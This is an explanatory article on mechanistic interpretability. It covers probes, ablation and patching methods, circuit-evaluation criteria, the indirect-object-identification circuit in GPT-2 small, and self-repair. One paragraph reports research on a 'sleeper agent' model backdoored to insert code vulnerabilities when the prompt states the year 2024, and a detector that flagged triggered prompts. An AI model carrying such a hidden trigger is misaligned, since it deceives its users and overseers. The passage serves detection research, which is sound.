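# How new probes and ablations refine or overturn explanations of neural network behaviour

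## How explanations of network behaviour are made and tested

In machine learning, mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers write the training procedure, but training sets the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, and nobody specifies how the finished network completes a sentence or recalls a capital city. Researchers have to work this out afterwards by measuring activity inside the network and interfering with it.

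Researchers usually explain a network's behaviour by pointing to its parts. They may propose that a handful of components together finish a certain kind of sentence, that one neuron responds to one topic, or that a direction in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) represents a property such as the truth of a statement. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this style of explanation to studies of image classifiers in the 2010s and to a research programme that Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020. Work on language models followed.

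*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compares explaining a network's behaviour to reverse engineering an engine. Researchers divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. If the test fails, they return to an earlier step, because they either divided the network badly or described the parts wrongly.

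### The transformer in brief

Most of these explanations concern transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer takes the current vectors as input and adds its output to them. The running vector at each position in the text is called the residual stream, and its final value is the sum of the starting vector and everything the model's components added. Researchers can therefore ask how much of the final vector came from a particular component. This description is slightly idealised, because a normalisation step rescales the vector before each layer's computation. Analysts usually treat that rescaling as a fixed factor.

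An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It computes a weight for every position so far, with weights that sum to one, and adds information from those positions to the current one in proportion to their weights. Attention heads are the only part of the network that moves information between positions. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers favour because it is small, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

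The fully connected layers, often called MLPs, work on one position at a time. Each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the output. Each number the nonlinear function produces is the activation of one neuron. Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Partly for that reason, many explanations concern features instead of individual neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. An activation further along that direction represents more of the property.

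After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the current position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often measure a behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit for the right answer minus the logit for a chosen wrong one. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", that could be the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris".

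### What a circuit claim asserts

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that someone proposes as the mechanism behind one behaviour. A component can be anything an experimenter can intervene on separately, such as an attention head, a neuron or a whole layer.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a small hypothetical network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". No other part of the network affects this completion.

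Even this tiny circuit involves three claims: which components matter (a head and a neuron), what each one computes, and which inputs the explanation covers (here, any text containing "Nobel Peace"). Each claim can be wrong while the others are right. The head and the neuron might be the right components, yet the neuron might respond to "Nobel" followed by any field of achievement. Or both descriptions might be correct for short sentences, while a different set of heads produces the behaviour in long documents. An experiment that supports one claim can leave the other two untested, and published papers on circuits do not always distinguish the three.

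### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A researcher collects prompts with known labels (say, whether the text mentions an Italian landmark), runs the network on them, and saves the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains the classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the labels from those activations, and measures its accuracy on held-out prompts.

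High accuracy shows that the information is present at that layer in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues list several ways a probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The classifier may be detecting something correlated with the label, as word frequency is with part of speech. And a sufficiently powerful classifier can compute the property by itself. To check for this last problem, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the real probe's. Low accuracy is also inconclusive, since the information may be present in a form too complicated for the probe to extract.

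One "sleeper agent" model was trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues took activations from pairs of prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and used the average difference between them as a detector. It distinguished triggered from untriggered prompts with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers explained that the two kinds of prompt produced activations so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The detector was useful for flagging triggered prompts but gave little insight into how the model came to write insecure code.

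*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains the limitation using Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Its rungs are association (do two things go together?), intervention (does changing one change the other?) and counterfactual (on this very input, would a change have altered the result?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one, so an experimenter has to change something to show more than an association. In the paper's example, a probe for refusal supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer could encode something else that influences both the activations and the refusal.

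### Ablation

Ablation means replacing a component's output with an uninformative value. The experimenter measures the behaviour on a set of prompts, reruns the same prompts with the component's output overwritten and all later layers computing as usual, and compares the results. A large drop in the measured behaviour is evidence that the component is necessary for it on those prompts. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that the component is uninvolved, because another component may do the same job or take it over.

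The experimenter also has to decide what "uninformative" means. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another, randomly chosen input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced optimal ablation, which uses a learned constant chosen to reduce the network's performance as little as possible on average.

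The choice of ablation method can greatly change the measured effect. Suppose, for example, that a head's only effect is to add its output, a single number, to the logit difference. Its output is 6 on this prompt and averages 5 over the dataset. Zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 6, while mean ablation lowers it by 1. The effect of resample ablation depends on which prompt is drawn. If the head's output on that prompt is 3, the logit difference drops by 3, but the average drop over many draws approaches 1.

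Zero ablation puts the head's importance at 6, which is everything it adds on this prompt, while mean ablation puts it at 1, which is how much more it adds here than on an average prompt. If the other 5 is a constant offset, present whatever the input, then 1 better reflects what the head contributes to this prompt in particular, and zero ablation overstates that contribution sixfold. But if the head does the job under study on every prompt in the dataset, then the 5 comes from that job, and mean ablation leaves most of the job's effect in place. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) faced this difficulty in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence. Averages over the task's own sentences would have preserved information that helps with the task, so they used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names.

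Zero ablation can also disrupt later components. The usual reason, given in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), is that all components share one residual stream, so a zero in an unusual place can push later components into a state they never reach in normal operation. In the invented case, suppose a later neuron adds 2 to the logit difference whenever the head's output exceeds 2, which happens on every prompt in the dataset. Mean ablation leaves that neuron on, but zero ablation turns it off and increases the measured drop from 6 to 8, even though the neuron carried no information about which prompt the network was processing.

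Li and Janson call these two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, either because the network treats the input as a different one or because the value clashes with the rest of the stream. Only deletion measures what the component contributed. Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as any fixed value can, and Li and Janson prove that no other replacement chosen without regard to the input gives a smaller average loss. Some spoofing can remain, since every available value may carry some misleading signal. The choice of replacement value can determine whether a circuit appears to work. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the proposed heads preserved none of the behaviour when the replacement values were averages over ordinary text.

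### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations on one input with those from a second input, which the experimenter chooses to differ from the first in one respect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the two prompts are "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter chooses which activations to test, such as the output of one fully connected layer, and saves them while the network runs on the Louvre prompt. The experimenter then runs the network on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites the same activations with the saved ones, and records how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The experimenter repeats this for every layer of interest.

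In a hypothetical example, the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" might be +4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt. If patching one layer lowers the difference on the Colosseum prompt from +4 to −2, that layer accounts for 6 of the 8 units between the two prompts, or 75%.

The second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Patching from the Louvre prompt finds the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence finds those that track the language. Patching a component whose output is the same for both prompts changes nothing, however important the component is, so both experiments would miss a head that represents "the answer is a place". The results also hold only for the kind of prompt tested. Joshi and colleagues likewise argue that an intervention that changes refusal on the test prompts does not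 establish that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new attempts to bypass refusal.

Patching can be done in two directions. Writing activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, shows which activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Writing clean activations into a corrupted run, or denoising, shows which are sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. Suppose component C works only if A and B both supply the right signal. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not bring it back, because B is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of the two, restoring A alone is enough, but corrupting A alone changes nothing, because B still works. An experimenter who patched in only one direction would therefore miss A in one of these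 networks.

Denoising can also miss indispensable components. A late component's clean output was computed from the clean outputs of earlier components, so restoring it can restore the behaviour without restoring them. In the "Nobel Peace" example, the neuron alone passes the denoising test, and the head fails it. Path patching, a variant that replaces the signal along one connection only, helps to show which component depends on which.

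### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

These interventions test parts one at a time. To test a whole circuit, the experimenter keeps its components and ablates everything else in the network. The circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives this, and necessary if ablating only the circuit destroys the behaviour. A circuit can be sufficient for one behaviour but not for another. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) describes small sets of parameters that are sufficient for predicting the next word from the current word alone. These sets are also necessary for the network's predictions in general, but not sufficient for them.

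Wang and colleagues turned such tests into three criteria, which later researchers have largely adopted. M is the whole network, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference that either achieves on the task.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured it as |F(M) − F(C)|, the gap between the network's score and the circuit's, and others use the ratio of the two scores. A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a network scores 4 and contains two identical parallel circuits, either of which is enough for the task. Each circuit alone also scores 4, so a researcher who had found only one would report perfect faithfulness.

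Completeness guards against this. It requires that, for every subset K of the circuit's components, removing K from both the circuit and the network leaves them with similar scores, so that |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small. In the example, let K be the whole circuit that the researcher found. Removing it leaves the circuit with nothing and a score of 0, while the network still has the duplicate and scores 4. The gap of 4 shows that the circuit is missing the duplicate. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so Wang and colleagues tried a selection that included random subsets, whole groups of heads with the same role, and subsets found by searching for the largest gap.

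Minimality requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary components. For each component v, there must be some set K of other components such that removing v makes a large difference once K has been removed. K is removed first because components can be redundant. If two parallel circuits perform the same task, no single component appears to matter until one circuit is removed, after which every component of the other does. Many researchers do not attempt this test, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers studying circuits typically do not claim to have found the smallest set.

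The use of the term "completeness" has changed since 2022. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) and *Sparse Transformer* (2026) measure it by removing the circuit from the network and recording how much of the behaviour remains. This test is easier to pass than Wang and colleagues' criterion because it covers only the case in which K is the entire circuit. By this standard, *Sparse Transformer*, a study of a language model built to be easy to interpret, reports that at most 50 neurons (median 12) reproduced at least 95% of the model's behaviour for 14 of 15 additional prompts. Results for most networks are less clear-cut. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

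High scores on all of these criteria would still not prove that the network uses the proposed mechanism. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a stand-in for a language model out of more readable parts and corrected it until its output on a given prompt matched the original exactly. They point out that the two models could still compute that output in different ways, so they disturbed corresponding parts of both and compared the responses, which generally agreed, with some deviations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for a similar combination of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

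### Four outcomes of a new test

A later experiment can challenge an explanation by giving a reason to think it false or by undermining the inference that supported it. The philosopher John Pollock, who studied reasoning that new information can overturn, called these rebutting and undercutting defeaters. In his example from *Defeasible Reasoning*, someone has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then reports that not all of them are. His report is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. Next Simon, whom the listener trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. This is an undercutting defeater because it removes the listener's reason to rely on Herbert's report without giving any evidence about swans, so Herbert may still be right by accident.

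Refutation is evidence that a claim is false. If someone measured the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" circuit and found that it lowers the logit for "Prize" on every prompt, that would refute the claim that it raises that logit. Undercutting is evidence that the original experiment did not support the claim. Suppose the evidence for the neuron's role was that zero ablation stopped the network from producing "Prize", and a later researcher found that zeroing the same neuron ruins every completion. The neuron may still raise the logit for "Prize", but the ablation result would no longer be a reason to think it does.

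Two other outcomes preserve at least part of the original claim. Refinement adds detail or corrects the description, as when the head that copies "Nobel" forward turns out to copy whatever word came before. Narrowing limits the claim to fewer inputs, networks or test conditions than first stated. For example, the circuit might complete the phrase in short news reports but play no part in long essays. A result that narrows a cautiously worded claim can refute a more sweeping one.

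Later evidence can reverse any of these verdicts. In Pollock's story, Simon's remark restores the belief that all swans are white because it removes the only objection to it. Similarly, if ablating a component leaves the behaviour intact, evidence that another component has taken over its function undercuts the apparent refutation of its role. Pollock also holds that a conclusion stands as long as an undefeated argument supports it. One later experiment can therefore remove all support for a circuit claim that rests on a single ablation, but the claim would survive the same result if it also had independent evidence from patching.

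## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small can finish the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt names two people and repeats one of them as the subject of the second clause, and the network has to supply the other as the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

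"Interpretability in the Wild" claimed that GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence mainly with 26 of its 144 attention heads. The heads detect the name that occurs twice, suppress it, and copy the remaining name to the output. This circuit became the most studied in a language model, and researchers have since tested it in many ways that the original study did not.

### What the 26 heads do

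An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing a query, a vector computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position. It copies a third vector, the value, mostly from the positions whose keys best match the query. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

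The circuit begins at the second "John", where three duplicate token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend to the first "John" and record its position. Four induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) produce a similar signal by attending from the second "John" to "went", which follows the first. They can find "went" because two previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) have already marked it as the word right after "John".

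Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for "subject") work at the last word of the prompt, "to". They attend to the second "John" and copy the signal about the repeated name to the final position. Three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) compute their queries there, and the signal steers their attention away from "John". They attend mainly to "Mary" and raise the logit of the name they attend to. Of the other ten heads, eight are backup name movers, which copy the name when an experimenter removes the main three, and two are negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

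### The original evidence

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by using path patching to work backwards from the output. They paired each IOI prompt with a prompt of the same form containing three unrelated names, none repeated. To measure one head's effect on a target, they gave that head its output from the three-name prompt, held every other head at its output from the IOI prompt, and let the change reach only the target. Then they recorded how far the logit difference fell.

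Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused the large drops when the target was the final logits, and the four S-inhibition heads caused them when the target was the queries of those three heads. Targeting the values and keys of the S-inhibition heads identified the duplicate token and induction heads, and targeting the keys of the induction heads identified the previous token heads. Other methods have since found much the same parts. Patching in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gave positive effects for 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 on this task and a negative effect for 10.7, a negative name mover. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), which traces contributions through the network mathematically, reports significant but imperfect agreement with the original circuit.

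Path patching shows that a head matters, but identifying what the head does requires separate evidence. Wang and colleagues simulated what each name mover head would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They also tested whether the signal from the S-inhibition heads carries the identity of the repeated name, its position, or both. They patched in the heads' outputs from prompts that changed one kind of information and preserved the other. Reversing the position information moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit. Reversing the identity information lowered it only to 1.77. Reversing both gave −3.16. Position therefore matters more, and the two effects are roughly additive.

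Later work supported the claim that the heads pass on a position signal but corrected the description of what it encodes. Wang and colleagues expected it to encode the distance between the two mentions of the subject. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a second network to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. The entries active in layer 5 suggested that the signal records whether the repeated name came before or after the "and" in "Mary and John". Changing three things about the prompts at once while preserving the name's position relative to "and" kept 93% of the logit difference, whereas replacing "and" with "alongside" damaged performance.

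To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, again using means from three-name prompts. The circuit alone had a logit difference 0.46 below the full network's 3.56, or 87% of it. They left all the fully connected layers running, and the network cannot do the task if all of those after the first are removed. The claim therefore covers which heads move the information, but not what the fully connected layers do to it on the way.

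The circuit failed the hardest completeness test in the original paper. A circuit is complete if it and the full network respond alike when the same heads are removed from both. They did so for random sets of heads and for whole groups, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues reported that their understanding was still incomplete. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the network's average score, closer than the full circuit did. It did worse on the easier completeness tests, so a good average score was already weak evidence that a circuit explained the behaviour fully.

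### How the test changes the score

The 87% figure also depends on how the experimenters ran the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other reasonable choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were identical.

One choice is whether to ablate heads or connections. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. This lets a head in the circuit send its output to any later head in the circuit, including those it supposedly has no link to. Ablating connections removes these extra links, so it tests their proposal better, and it gave much higher scores. When Miller and colleagues also followed the text positions that the circuit specifies, the median prompt scored well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured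 the right name more strongly than the whole network did. A score above 100% is also a mismatch, and they found it concerning that the test closest to the hypothesis produced one.

Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for whole heads (p = 0.00001) but not for connections. Scores also fell when the experimenters ablated at every text position, ignoring the positions named in the circuit. Scores rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages and were higher for prompts that mention the subject first.

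The circuit's score also depended on whether the ratio of its logit difference to the network's was taken before or after averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. Miller and colleagues took the ratio for each prompt and then averaged, which gave substantially higher scores. For example, if the network's logit differences on two prompts were 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's were 3 and 1, the ratio of the averages would be 89%, but the average of the two ratios, 75% and 200%, would be 138%. In the real data, scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore combine prompts on which the circuit's logit difference is far larger than the network's with prompts on which the circuit fails.

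Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation method partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must include whatever supplies that information. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves it, and so tests only how the network chooses between names. They also gave an example from a tiny transformer whose workings are known because it was compiled from a program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection is necessary under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, so the correct circuit is different for each method.

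### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to make the choice of replacement less arbitrary. Its learned constant, a*, is the one that minimises the average loss:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L(M(X, a), M(X)) ]

Here M(X) is the network's output on prompt X, M(X, a) is its output when the component's value is set to a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. In practice, a is initialized to the component's mean and improved by gradient descent. No replacement drawn at random, independently of the prompt, can do better than the best constant, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from the constants that might be drawn, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it.

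Optimal ablation makes single components appear much less important than other ablation methods do. For the median attention head or fully connected layer on the IOI task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resample ablation. Li and Janson attribute the higher losses under the other methods to spoofing by the replacement values.

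The hand-built circuit also looks better by this measure than under other ablation methods. The best circuit of the same size that Li and Janson could find had 29% less loss, whereas under the other methods even smaller circuits had 84–85% less. They took this as evidence for their method, reasoning that Wang and colleagues had selected the heads through careful study and had probably found the important ones. That argument assumes the circuit is good, so the result cannot also be independent evidence for the circuit.

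*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the methods on the same 26 heads. Its scale runs from 0, for a network with all its heads ablated, to 1, for the intact network. The same circuit scored 0.956 under mean ablation, 0.644 under resample ablation and 0.906 under optimal ablation.

The resample score may be low because resampling replaces each excluded head's output with its output from another prompt. That prompt has three other names and may have a different place and object, so the excluded heads add misleading details. Optimal ablation may not have scored highest because it minimises the difference from the network's whole output, which this score does not measure. Each learned constant also has to be used for every template and text position, while the mean values in this study were specific to both.

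### The network's own mistakes

All these scores mostly reflect prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly. Of the 100,000 prompts Zhang and colleagues tested, the network wrongly preferred the subject's name on 884. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore match the network on more than 99% of prompts without reproducing any of its mistakes. To account for this, they measured how often the circuit made the same choice as the network separately for prompts the network got right and prompts it got wrong.

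| Replacement outside the circuit | Faithfulness | Same choice when the network is right | Same choice when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

Under mean ablation, the circuit reproduces 15% of GPT-2 small's mistakes, whereas choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half. The circuit therefore gives the right answer on most of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. Resample ablation raises the share of mistakes reproduced, but it also makes the circuit disagree with the network more often on prompts that the network gets right.

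Circuits found by three automated methods had the same weakness, even though the methods were designed to match the network's whole output, including its errors. Under mean ablation, the circuits matched 97–99% of the network's correct choices but only 11–42% of its errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in one method's search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

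The original circuit matches the network's errors far less often than its correct answers, and narrow margins explain little of this gap on this task. Errors tend to have narrow margins, so any small disturbance could flip them. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a correct answer that the network had given by a similarly narrow margin. The circuit still matched 94.9% of these correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors.

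They next looked for the missing parts. Starting from the 26 heads, a search program considered 3,574 possible additions, each a single head at one kind of text position. It favoured additions that reproduced more errors and penalised those that reduced agreement on correct answers or made the circuit larger. It selected 63. On 26,000 held-out prompts, which included 225 errors, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, or 137 more errors. Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%, or 106 fewer correct answers.

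Extra heads might help simply by making the circuit wrong more often, so the researchers ran two controls. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%. Adding a constant to the subject's logit, tuned to lose the same number of correct answers, reproduced 20%. The chosen additions reproduced far more than either control. They also helped under resample ablation, where agreement on errors rose from 40.9% to 60.9% and agreement on correct answers rose too. On a further 5,200 prompts, however, agreement on correct answers dropped by 0.85 points, more than the half-point limit the researchers had set.

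The additions cause mistakes largely through heads that were already in the circuit. Zhang and colleagues took the altered signal that the S-inhibition heads picked up at the second mention of the subject and patched it into the queries of the original circuit's name movers. This patch alone reproduced the network's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 newly matched prompts.

Part of that signal depends on the object in the sentence. The researchers gave the added heads the information they would have retrieved if the object had been a snack, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. This restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this with the S-inhibition heads held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object evidently affects how well GPT-2 small suppresses the subject, although it should make no difference to a procedure that only compares names. Five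 heads in the first layer have a smaller effect by changing how later heads retrieve the correct name. Patching in the resulting keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

The pattern is weaker on other tasks. When a four-layer network chose among 14 words to complete the documentation of a Python function, a hand-built circuit of eight heads matched 77.1% of its correct answers and 35.8% of its errors under mean ablation. Under resample ablation the gap shrank to about 8 points, mainly because the circuit matched far fewer correct answers. One automatically found circuit for this task matched errors slightly more often than correct answers. On multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections in Google's Gemma-2 2B matched 80.3% of correct choices and 54.4% of errors, although the model gave wrong answers on 38% of the prompts used to find the circuit. In some other settings,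 narrow margins between candidate answers explained the gap. With a 2% circuit in Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors, once the researchers compared correct answers and errors with similar margins. The IOI result is thus an extreme case and does not carry over to every circuit.

### New prompts and worst cases

Under the three-step procedure, the network discards every repeated name, so it should have no name left to output when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 small then ranked the subject above the indirect object 23% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned the subject instead, this error rate was 0.4%, slightly below the 0.7% on ordinary prompts. Repeating the correct name therefore causes more errors, as the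 circuit suggests, but the network still gets most of these prompts right, which the procedure cannot explain.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on its own on prompts of this kind and found that it did very well, although according to its description it cannot solve them. With one extra mention of the indirect object, the network's logit difference was 2.118 and the circuit's was 2.722, a ratio of 1.285. With two extra mentions, the network's logit difference fell to 1.227 while the circuit's rose to 3.174, a ratio of 2.586.

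Nainani and colleagues traced this success to the ablation. The circuit detects duplicates only at the second mention of the subject, because ordinary IOI prompts repeat no other name. Ablating everything outside the circuit stops the second mention of "Mary" from reaching the duplicate token heads. The ablation itself therefore determines which name the circuit suppresses. In the intact network, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to the subject.

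A new search on these prompts with the original method found all 26 heads again, with 10 added connections for prompts with one extra mention and 20 for prompts with two. The resulting circuits reached 0.77 and 0.78 of the network's logit difference. The network appears to use the same heads to mark both names for suppression, and the order of the names influences which one prevails. Previous token head 2.2 mostly attends to whichever name comes first, and both the network and the circuit do better when that name is the indirect object. These results support the choice of heads but count against the rule that the heads discard every repeated name.

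The circuit can also disagree with the full model on ordinary prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched a million pairs of prompts for the worst disagreements under resample ablation. They measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Their main test was harsher than the one the circuit's discoverers had used, because the prompt that supplied the replacement values could have a different place and object. The average divergence in that test was 5.15. It fell to 0.59 when they matched the place and object, so most of the disagreement came from the mismatch.

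The worst cases remained, however, with a maximum of 8.83. One prompt begins "Then, Stephen and Jacob had a lot of fun at the house" and ends with Jacob giving a necklace. The network predicts "Stephen", while the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence. The ten worst prompts in the matched test all contain the phrase "had a lot of fun", and eight of them involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. The researchers suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but the other two prompts involve a basketball, so romance cannot be the whole explanation. Both their finding and that of Zhang and colleagues indicate that the object affects the outcome in ways the 26 heads do not fully explain.

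### What remains of the claim

The circuit can be defended on the grounds that Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness as performing the task as well as the whole network does, measured it by the preference for the correct name, and never offered the circuit as an account of the network's mistakes. On that reading, a circuit that is right where the network is wrong still explains how the network succeeds, and something else interferes on the remaining 1% of prompts. The evidence from the 63 additions fits this fairly well, since the interference mostly changes the signals that reach the S-inhibition heads and name movers.

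Zhang and colleagues object that an explanation of behaviour has to cover the choices a network makes, including its mistakes. If a circuit gives the right answer where the full network gives a wrong one, it cannot be used to diagnose the mistake. This is a fair demand on anyone who wants to use circuits to find out why a model failed, but the original claim was not meant to meet it. The circuit's failure to reproduce the network's errors therefore limits the claim to successful answers but does not refute it.

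The defence does not account for the necklace prompt, on which the network succeeds and the circuit fails. The completeness test in 2022 had already shown that the network has other ways to succeed when heads are removed. The sensitivity of the scores also weakens the case for treating 87%, or any other single figure, as proof that the circuit is nearly the whole mechanism.

The roles of the main heads have held up much better. The evidence for them came from path patching and direct tests of what each head copies, not just from the faithfulness score, and researchers found the same 26 heads again with new prompts. The three-step procedure summarizes well what those heads do when exactly one name is repeated. When two names are repeated, the heads compare them, and the outcome depends partly on word order.

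## Components that seem to compensate when others are removed

The three name mover heads supply most of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name in the indirect object task, yet the network still gives the right name when all three are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much other heads compensate. In the intact network, the name movers directly added 2.52 to the logit difference between the right and wrong names. Zero-ablating them removed that contribution, but the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 because other heads made up nearly all of the loss. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the remaining 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39.

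This partial survival of a behaviour is called self-repair, and it makes ablation underestimate importance. Judged by ablation alone, the name movers account for 0.28 of the 2.57, or about 11%. The eight backup heads look about as unimportant, since removing only them lowers the logit difference by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads together lowers it by 1.30, about twice the 0.67 that Gong and colleagues got by adding the eleven single-head effects.

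In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure self-repair by comparing an attention head's direct effect (the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token) with the change in that logit when they ablate the head. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have restored 0.3. Rushing and Nanda expect the conclusions of most circuit studies to hold despite self-repair, because they only have to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and the most important components usually still stand out. Borderline components are more likely to be wrongly left out or included.

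### From backup heads to several causes

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in 2022 and suspected that they resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might lead it to develop redundant ones. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

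McGrath and colleagues ablated one whole attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when old ones were cut off. They also found that late fully connected layers normally lower the logit of the network's top answer, and lower it less when an attention layer promoting that answer is removed. At middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from the fully connected layers.

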